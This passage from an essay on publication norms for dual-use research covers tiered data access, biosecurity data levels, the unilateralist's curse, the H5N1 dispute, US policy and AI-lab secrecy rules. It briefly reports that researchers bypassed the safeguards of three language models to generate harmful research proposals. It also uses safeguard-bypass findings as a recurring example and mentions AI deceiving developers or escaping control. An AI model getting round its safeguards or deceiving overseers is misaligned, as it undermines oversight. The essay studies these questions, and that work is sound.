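The team gave the material it still wanted to withhold to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in the podcast that they had asked what each item would add for someone who could already use public tools. This is the marginal contribution test, and she said that it allowed them to publish more. They sorted the rest into three tiers:

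- the altered protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software had caught;
- the computer code for the whole study.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment so that the arrangement can continue indefinitely, and believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

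IBBIS intends to approve most applicants who have a legitimate reason for access. Those without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one, and anyone it rejects is told why and can dispute the decision. This is an improvement on the botulinum case, because outsiders have a way to check the work and the secrecy can end.

Controlled access fails when an approved reader leaks the material or has it stolen, and the risk grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance per year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one leak within three years is then about 6% with 20 readers and about 45% with 200. The right number of readers depends on the work they need to do. A handful of laboratories can check whether a toxin responds to an antitoxin, but improving the world's screening software may take many more people.

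A host can lower the risk by never handing over a copy of the data. In a "trusted research environment", approved researchers send programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, for example, gives researchers in England access to health records in this way. The method suits data that people want to analyse, but it would do little to reduce the risk from a paper whose dangerous part is one sentence that a reader can remember.

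### Biosecurity data levels

IBBIS controls access to the data from a single study, whereas *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for whole classes of biological data that people could use to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Producing new biological data also takes money and expertise, while computing power and programming help are easy to find, so the data may be the easiest thing to control.

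The proposal has five levels. The name recalls the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who used what |
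| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses that are likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of the planned use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential human pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

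The rules would cover only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues hope that the rules would also make it safer to release AI models openly. A developer can leave hazardous data out of training, but someone else can then train the released model on it, as Black and colleagues did with Evo 2. This is harder if the data isn't freely available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, in language models, reversing this exclusion takes far more computing than undoing safeguards added after training, but it leaves open whether the same is true of biological models.

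Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on data that connects a virus's genes to its behaviour, because they assume a model can't easily predict that behaviour just from the genes. They say this assumption needs testing. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that approach improves enough, a model trained on lightly controlled level 1 data could acquire the dangerous ability, and the controls on levels 3 and 4 would achieve much less.

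The most practical criticism is that the controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, considers what would have happened if the levels had been in force in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early data on how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel of experts would have had to decide to lift them before anyone knew how significant this outbreak was.

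One answer would be to reverse the default and keep data on a newly discovered human virus open until a panel votes to restrict it. This would weaken the controls for new viruses. That may be acceptable for a virus already spreading between people, because it can do most of its damage without anyone misusing it.

Other scientists have opposed such restrictions altogether. In 2004 the US National Research Council advised against limiting access to the genomes of microbes, even those that might serve as weapons. Russo reported in *NRC wants genome data unfettered* that the committee's chair, Stanley Falkow, saw "much more to be gained by having the free interaction among scientists". Bloomfield and colleagues disagree with the committee less than it seems, since their levels leave bacterial genomes unrestricted and put only light controls on viral ones. AI has weakened Falkow's argument somewhat,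 because a model trained on thousands of genomes may now supply part of the expertise that a misuser needed in 2004 to make use of one.

Restricting data also reduces model performance. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI models are built on all the data available, so a developer who excludes much of it falls behind. Under the proposal, approved researchers could still train on restricted data in a secure environment, but no existing one has handled very large training runs.

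*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers as endorsing a general appeal against misuse, made after the Asilomar anniversary conference. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstated this support by reporting that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, because a researcher could endorse the appeal and still reject the framework's five levels.

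Controls could also apply to tools or users instead of data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling access to the tools, partly because a host that manages access can also see how people use them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) favors checking the user because checking the content works badly in biology. Nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do, so a filter can't tell which designs are dangerous.

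### Redaction when a model can fill the gaps

In 2019 Lewis and colleagues listed some gentle forms of obscurity that might slow down people who want to misuse research. Scientists could avoid spelling out how someone might misuse a discovery, or write in jargon that only professionals understand. They could also rely on papers seldom including practical know-how. Lewis and colleagues warned that these barriers might not last, and language models have already removed most of the jargon barrier.

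Models can also suggest misuses that a paper doesn't mention. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) selected 51 recent language technology papers that they thought people could misuse. They had three leading 2025 models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, turn each paper into a proposal for harmful research. All three models produced proposals that the researchers considered technically plausible, but only after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. The plausible proposals covered all five subject areas, including research on bias and fairness.

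Editors tend to redact papers that look dangerous, but papers that look harmless may also be misused. If a model can find a harmful use for a tool that measures bias, an editor may not know which papers need redacting.

The study is weaker evidence of actual danger. Nobody carried out the proposals. The same three models scored them for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness, and they often disagreed, with OpenAI's model giving the highest overall scores and Google's the lowest. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people have to make such judgments for now. They also didn't test what the models could have proposed without the papers, so we don't know how much each paper added. Because the models received the full papers, the study can't show whether redacting them would have helped.

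Whether redaction still works probably depends on what is withheld. If a team leaves out its code, a good model may write a replacement from the description. The uplift trials support this, since AI helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. IBBIS's top tier is therefore likely to lose its value first. Alexanian said the withheld material would mainly save a misuser the work of setting up public tools, and AI agents are getting better at that work.

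A missing measurement is harder to replace. Nobody could have worked out the new toxin's exact gene sequence from the 2013 paper, because someone had to read it from the bacteria. But if enough closely related data is public, a model may be able to fill part of the gap, as the retraining of Evo 2 suggests.

Redaction also leaves the idea hazard in place. AI may increase that hazard, because someone who knows that an approach works can have a model keep trying until it finds the details.

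A team could test its redaction by giving the shortened paper to a capable model in a secure environment, asking for the missing part, and having an expert judge the answer. If the model succeeds, leaving out the detail protects almost nobody, and the team should consider either publishing the detail or withholding the finding too. If the model fails, the team has learned less, because someone intent on misuse can spend longer on the problem and will have a better model next year. The team might then set a date to repeat the test with a newer model.

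### Who loses access

Partial publication makes a study harder to repeat, especially for researchers who aren't well known. To get the data behind the *Science* paper, a well-known professor has to fill in a form and wait, while a graduate student at a little-known university has to convince a committee that the university is real and the purpose is serious. Depending on its terms, the confidentiality agreement may also prevent critics from publishing their evidence.

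Researchers who request controlled access could wait a long time, judging by American experience with genetic privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to answer a request for human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and they can rarely appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body.

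Checks on affiliation create a similar problem for AI models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a model should answer advanced questions on subjects such as bioengineering only for people whose institutions vouch for them. Wybitul argues that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and that its wording doesn't show which. He concedes that these checks would reduce some people's privacy and make access unequal. Independent safety researchers, many of whom have no institution to vouch for them, would be among the first affected.

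Secure environments are also expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with usage fees covering part of its running costs. That would help small American laboratories, but a laboratory in a poorer country might be the first to see a new disease and still have to ask a foreign committee for permission to study related data.

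But a shared platform that admitted foreign researchers and waived its fees could also help such a laboratory. The analysis would run on the host's computers, so a scientist with a laptop and an approved project could do work that their own laboratory couldn't afford.

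## Who decides: single researchers, review boards and governments

A team can weigh harm and benefit carefully and still do damage by acting alone. Other teams may have the same result, and it becomes public if any one of them publishes it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five teams have each found the same way to bypass a model's safeguards, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 59% (0.9⁵). In the other 41% of cases, at least one team publishes, and the restraint of the others achieves very little. With ten teams, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

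chance that somebody publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each team's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of teams. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Everyone in their model wants to do good, and people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the pessimists' mistakes have no effect, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

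"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The two students who released their copy of GPT-2 similarly undercut OpenAI's staged release.

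The 41% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. Safety researchers often train together and read the same forums, so they may well make the same mistake. If all five teams always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 10%, the same as for one team. The true figure for five similar teams is probably somewhere in between.

### Remedies and the opposite mistake

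The obvious remedy is for the teams to talk to each other, which may settle the matter if one has noticed a danger that the others missed. But a team may not know who else has the result, and asking around could spread it. People can also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

A team that can't consult anyone can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if every other team has held back, and in that case it is probably the most optimistic. It should therefore require a larger estimated benefit than if it were the only team. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues measure benefits in units of the typical error in an estimate. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

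Bostrom and colleagues accept that few people could do this calculation for a real paper, but a rough version is easy. If a team learns that other researchers found the same thing months ago and didn't publish it, the team should count that as a reason against publishing, unless the other researchers were just slow to write it up.

The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members think the group is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." The group could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. It could even let an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, since one person's mistakes can favor either acting or holding back, but that would ignore what everyone else knows.

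A group can also create the opposite problem by giving every member a veto. The table compares three decision rules for five people who each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a result.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of blocking a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one person can block | 0.001% | 41% |

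Many organisations require signatures from a manager, a lawyer, a security team and others, which gives each signatory a veto, though few organisations would describe it that way. If harmful and useful results are equally common, giving each of five people a veto does better than a majority vote only when publishing a harmful result is at least 47 times as bad as blocking a useful one. That could be true of a method for starting a pandemic, but it is unlikely to be true of most jailbreaks.

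Organisers of a vote also have to decide who takes part. The people able to publish a result are those who thought the work worth doing, while others may have dropped the question because it looked dangerous. A vote that excludes those who dropped it will lean towards publication. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, though this is hard to do while keeping the result secret.

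Critics of conformity can point to Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that greater conformity might not have improved the past, but they argue that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. They also argue that scholars used to be too deferential, whereas today's scientists win prizes for being first. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession about the past.

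The Ellsberg case is a good argument against letting insiders decide whether the public learns about the insiders' own failures. It is a weaker argument for publishing a dangerous method, because citizens don't need the method to hold anyone to account. A safety team that finds a company hiding a dangerous flaw may also know how to exploit it, but the team can reveal that the flaw exists without explaining how.

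### The H5N1 papers

The best-documented test of a review board is the dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu studies, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each modified the H5N1 virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, and before these studies scientists had not known whether it could spread through the air among mammals.

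Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. The board had considered a similar question in 2005, when researchers reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, and had favoured open publication.

This time the board unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on 20 December 2011. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said that the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits.

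The advice was not binding. The journals would consider shortened papers only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the missing details could get them. The government started designing a system for sharing those details. On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers, including both research teams, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible, and later extended it.

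In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable". Nobody had a system for sharing the redacted details, and setting one up across many countries would take too long. They also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. They preferred that both papers be published in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

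The participants in the WHO study group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that funded their research, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They knew the subject well but were hardly neutral.

The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members questioned both authors, heard from flu specialists and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

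The majority gave several reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had explained that the modified virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. Knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Members also worried that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it withheld information they could use.

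The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper could still help somebody cause harm in the near future. They also doubted its benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature, and watching for the laboratory's mutations could then distract people from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

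### Why the board had no middle option

The board reversed its position partly because of new evidence and partly because the option it had chosen in December was no longer available by March.

Export law covers information as well as equipment, so a government can require a licence before a scientist sends certain technical details abroad. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly, as Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Once the two bird flu research groups agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption, and it became illegal to send the details to foreign colleagues without a licence. The countries where H5N1 was circulating needed the details most, and nearly all of them were abroad.

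The board's own meeting had the same problem. Foreign experts could read the revised papers only after both governments had issued special licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told NPR that officials had ruled out "a sharing system for only some people and not others." The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

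One member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. The March vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the board had come to think the papers safe, since some of the twelve may have just preferred full publication to none.

NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence. He first said he would submit the paper without one, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, as KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study* reported. He received the licence on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

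For a few weeks, one government could block a paper that the US board, NIH and the WHO group had all agreed to publish. It had no such power over Kawaoka's paper. Bostrom and colleagues later pointed out that deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, so that the most permissive country decides for the rest.

Fouchier's employer later challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already received his licence. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the appeal court never decided whether the government had been entitled to demand one.

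The board did well to change its advice when it received new information, and to publish its votes and the dissenters' reasons. But it didn't see the papers until the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his in Malta. It had no power to stop anyone from posting the details online, and its main recommendation depended on a sharing system that still didn't exist in November 2012. Thirteen years later, IBBIS set one up for the data from Microsoft's protein study.

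That November, the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) proposed four signs that an H5N1 study might need restricted communication: the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and a misuser would need little further information or skill. A study didn't have to show all four. The board acknowledged that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments", as its own 12–6 split had shown.

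### US policy since the dispute

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012. It required regular review of federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The board welcomed the policy because reviewers would now look for problems before and during a project, instead of when a manuscript was ready. In 2024 the government replaced this policy and the rules that followed it with a single policy covering both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

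President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025, just before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required funding agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and called for a new policy. The US Government approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. It is the current policy as of December 2026.

The new US government policy on high-risk life science research covers dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern" (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Earlier policies generally required extra review for the riskiest experiments. The new one bars federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could lead to any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing an extinct one back. An American scientist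 could no longer get federal money to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus, although the government's advisers supported publishing that work in 2005.

The policy also requires researchers and universities to identify work that could cause serious harm, and to weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. An independent board, instead of the funding agency, will assess any project that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that anyone who breaks the rules could lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

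These changes address two weaknesses of the H5N1 review. Under the new policy, someone would have questioned Fouchier's experiment before it began, and NIH would not have been judging research it wanted to fund. But the policy's vague wording is a serious problem. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins and one of Lewis's co-authors, thinks it is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. A researcher who can't tell whether an experiment is forbidden may drop it even if the independent board would have approved it.

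The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies apply its wording. It gave them 120 days to issue detailed guidance, with a deadline in November 2026. On the day the policy was released, NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was still working with other agencies on how to implement it. In August, NIH also proposed a broader biosafety policy that would strengthen the committees overseeing such work at each research institution. Comments on that draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), closed on 19 October.

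Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the policy does little about AI beyond having the White House science office convene agencies to monitor how AI and biology are coming together. An AI safety team with a worrying result will usually have to rely on its own judgment or its employer's internal policy.

### What the Partnership on AI recommends

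The Partnership on AI published six recommendations for responsible publication, addressed to individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. All three groups can affect what a team is free to do. A conference might reject a paper because the team withheld its training data and the conference requires authors to release all data. Or a team might discover a danger halfway through a project after accepting a grant on condition that it publish everything. In both cases, somebody set the terms before anyone knew what the study would find.

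The Partnership offers researchers several ways to time a release. They can wait until protections are in place, publish in stages, or announce a date in advance. They can also set a date to reconsider, or tie publication to an event, such as when another group is about to publish the same thing.

The Partnership on AI discusses internal review by organisations before publication, ranging from a checklist to approval in several stages. Review helps an organisation understand the risks better, but researchers may avoid it if it is slow. The Partnership therefore suggests clearing low-risk work quickly and saving careful discussion for the rest. It also worries that small organisations could be at a disadvantage if everyone came to expect elaborate reviews.

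Coordinated disclosure is harder to arrange for AI than for software because it is often unclear whom to tell. If a new method makes convincing fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to notify. A team could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, so somebody would have to check.

### A proposed committee for AI safety research

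In a July 2026 paper on epistemic norms, Navaie sets out a more detailed procedure. The paper proposes the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), under which researchers would publish as much evidence as they safely can. Navaie also specifies who may grant an exception for hazardous information, and how.

The code has four levels of disclosure. The right-hand column applies them to a team that has found a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

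| Level | What researchers release | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | Publish everything, including the prompts |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the parts that would help a misuser, and with a record of why | Publish the finding but leave out the prompts |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to checked outsiders who agree to conditions | Give the prompts to two other laboratories |
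| L3, delayed release | The result's existence and the reason for waiting now, and the material later | Announce the weakness and publish once developers have fixed it |

To restrict any information from a study, the team needs a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the necessary knowledge is a company secret, the company's safety team can take the outside expert's place. The company must still name an external reviewer if the team claims the study will reduce the risk of catastrophe. When people will use a study to justify releasing a model, the decision goes to a permanent board that keeps minutes, like those that approve medical experiments.

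The committee completes and signs a written record with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible that is and how much harm it would do;
- whether redaction, reporting only totals or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- which of the four levels applies;
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

If any part is missing, the committee may refuse the restriction. If the committee approves it, a public log lists the level, the kinds of material withheld, the reconsideration date and the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or secrecy that continues past the reconsideration date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

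ECAISA's rules would have helped in the botulinum toxin case. A rival laboratory that doubted the claim about antitoxins could have asked for a second review, and one would have taken place on a set date even if nobody had complained.

ECAISA is still a proposal. Navaie tested its accompanying scoring system by grading eight well-known papers, and a second person graded three of them. The two agreed on 83% of 24 scores. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that two people can apply the system in much the same way, though the sample is tiny. The test didn't assess whether the committee makes good decisions about hazardous results. Navaie plans larger studies and eventually a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory, and until then calls the code "not a validated intervention".

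The procedure also guards only against wrongly withholding material, because a team needs the committee's approval to withhold but not to publish. An overoptimistic team, the kind that causes the unilateralist's curse, would therefore publish without the committee's review. A conference could fix this by asking for the same five-part record when a team wants to publish a working attack in full.

The public log could also create an idea hazard. If a team records that it has withheld a working attack on a certain kind of model, misusers learn that the attack exists. Navaie keeps the entries brief for this reason. For a few results, even a brief entry may reveal too much, and the team might have to delay it until developers have had time to respond.

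### Too late, too little expertise, too much secrecy

Observers of review boards often complain that the boards see research too late, and the US board said the same of itself in 2012. ECAISA shares this weakness, because its committee meets when a team already has something to withhold. Reviewing plans instead, as the new US policy does for biology, helps only with dangers that somebody can foresee. Fouchier's group, for example, was surprised by how well its experiment worked.

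After the H5N1 dispute, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project, especially about security and politics, which most of them know little about. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy replied that those offices were not independent and that dual use involved more than exports.

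A commission like this would be most useful when a team is deciding whether to extend a study, but it would depend on researchers asking for help. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and was convinced that his experiment complied with it.

Expertise is a harder problem because the people who understand a result best usually work in the same field, and may know the authors or want to do similar experiments. The Partnership on AI points out that researchers are rarely trained to assess risks to society. It suggests a shared pool of advisers, including security specialists, social scientists, science fiction writers and people from communities that the research might affect, all bound by confidentiality agreements. Five specialists from one field might all miss the same thing. Advisers from a mixed pool would probably make more independent mistakes,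 and that independence is why the majority vote in the table works so well.

To limit the risk of a leak, a team could give most of its advisers only a general description and show the dangerous details to one or two.

The last complaint is that a board can make secrecy look respectable when it has nothing to do with safety. The Partnership on AI warns that a company might claim to be publishing responsibly when it is protecting its intellectual property. ECAISA makes this harder by requiring signatures and allowing appeals, but for studies that make more modest claims, the lead researcher, the safety reviewer and the safety team could all work for the same company. Even if they are honest, they might find it easy to agree that a commercially valuable result is too dangerous to share.

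Review boards can also be too willing to release work. Researchers need publications, and a company may gain by releasing a tool that others then build on. A board made up of a team's colleagues will feel those pressures too, so it helps to include someone with no stake in the decision.

A small team without a review board can get most of the benefit of one in an afternoon by filling in the five-part record and showing it to two outsiders, one who usually favours openness and one who usually doesn't. If both would make the same decision as the team, the team can be fairly confident in its decision. If the cautious one objects, the team should find out why before publishing.

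## What AI safety researchers and laboratories do in practice

Most AI safety teams have no outside board to consult, so what they publish depends largely on their employer's rules, if there are any. Two small organisations have explained their publication rules in unusual detail.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in California that worked on AI safety long before most of the field existed. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Reversing the usual practice in science, staff would keep results inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

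MIRI's researchers wanted to understand how a system that pursues goals works. They worried mainly that this understanding might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it, and less about people misusing it. They gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its own findings would resemble, so it preferred to hold them back, possibly for a very long time.

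Some of MIRI's reasons for its new policy were unrelated to danger. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders takes time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders would get much from them. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas that might turn out to be hazardous, and that they thought more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. The policy let them tell a colleague about an idea first and assess its danger later, before telling the public.

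Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was also private, and MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of the rest.

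Secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else, though it may not have caused it, since plenty of ambitious research fails even when it is done openly. Outsiders couldn't look for the flaw in the theory or check whether the withheld ideas would have sped up AI. Another group could spend years on a similar approach without knowing why the first attempt failed. A failed project is a good occasion to reconsider what to release, because an approach that doesn't work is less likely to help anyone build something powerful.

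In 2023 MIRI decided to prioritize policy and public communication over research because it had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI (2024) also reported that it had scaled back its research ambitions in 2021 and 2022. The 2018 policy therefore probably affects a smaller share of its work than it once did.

### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up AI, such as a faster training method. It also guards against attention hazards. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because other people would then learn that the technique is worth trying.

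Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Specified groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Conjecture made its chief executive, Connor Leahy, the coordinator who knows every secret. As a student, Leahy had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. When a member wants to let someone new into a secret, everyone who already knows it can object. Leahy settles any objection and can also veto someone the whole team has approved.

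Staff share secrets by word of mouth where possible. Anyone, including a senior manager, who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, unless he is the suspect, when a named deputy decides.

Conjecture keeps the lists short because large groups rarely keep secrets. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will is 21% (0.95³⁰). Even if each person has a 99% chance, the chance that all 30 will is 74%.

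These rules make it much easier to declare a project secret than to lift the secrecy later. A single objection is enough to stop a release, so a harmless project can easily stay secret by mistake, as in any group where everyone has a veto. Conjecture chose to lean towards caution because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It planned to review the policy and the access lists every quarter, but secrets don't expire under the policy. A fixed date for reconsidering each secret, as in Navaie's proposed code, would help.

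Conjecture made its chief executive the coordinator because it reasonably wanted whoever sets its strategy to know what everyone is working on. But a chief executive also has the most to gain from keeping a useful technique away from competitors. The trusted outsiders vote only when the company wants to publish something, so they have no say over what it keeps secret.

### Speeding up AI in general

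MIRI and Conjecture were both guarding against a harm that can occur without anyone misusing the research. A safety finding may help ordinary companies, acting legally and intending no harm, build more capable models. People who think advanced AI could escape human control want as much time as possible to prepare, and such a finding would leave them with less.

In 2023, safety researchers argued on the forum LessWrong about how to handle dual-use research. Their main example was interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Developers could use that knowledge to detect a model that is deceiving them, and perhaps to design a better model.

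*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post from that year, describes a possible case of the second use. In December 2022 researchers published H3, a new design for language models. In a standard model, the computing needed to relate the parts of a text to each other grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 10,000 words needs 100 times as much as one of 1,000. With the new method, it would need only about 13 times as much. H3's designers had drawn on work by interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic on how models continue a pattern. The case study quotes the team behind a follow-up design, Hyena, as writing that its work "would not have been possible" without such research.

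The post's author doubted that either paper would bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability with advances in AI before, but none had made it into the leading models. This is only moderately reassuring, because H3 was a few months old at the time. The same commenter pointed out that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

Another post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), drew a long discussion. One reader argued that far fewer people work on interpretability than on making models more capable, so publishing helps the smaller group most. Others quoted someone who expected interpretability tools to improve as early cars and guns did, through small changes made by thousands of users. He would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years' time if everyone could by then look inside their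 models.

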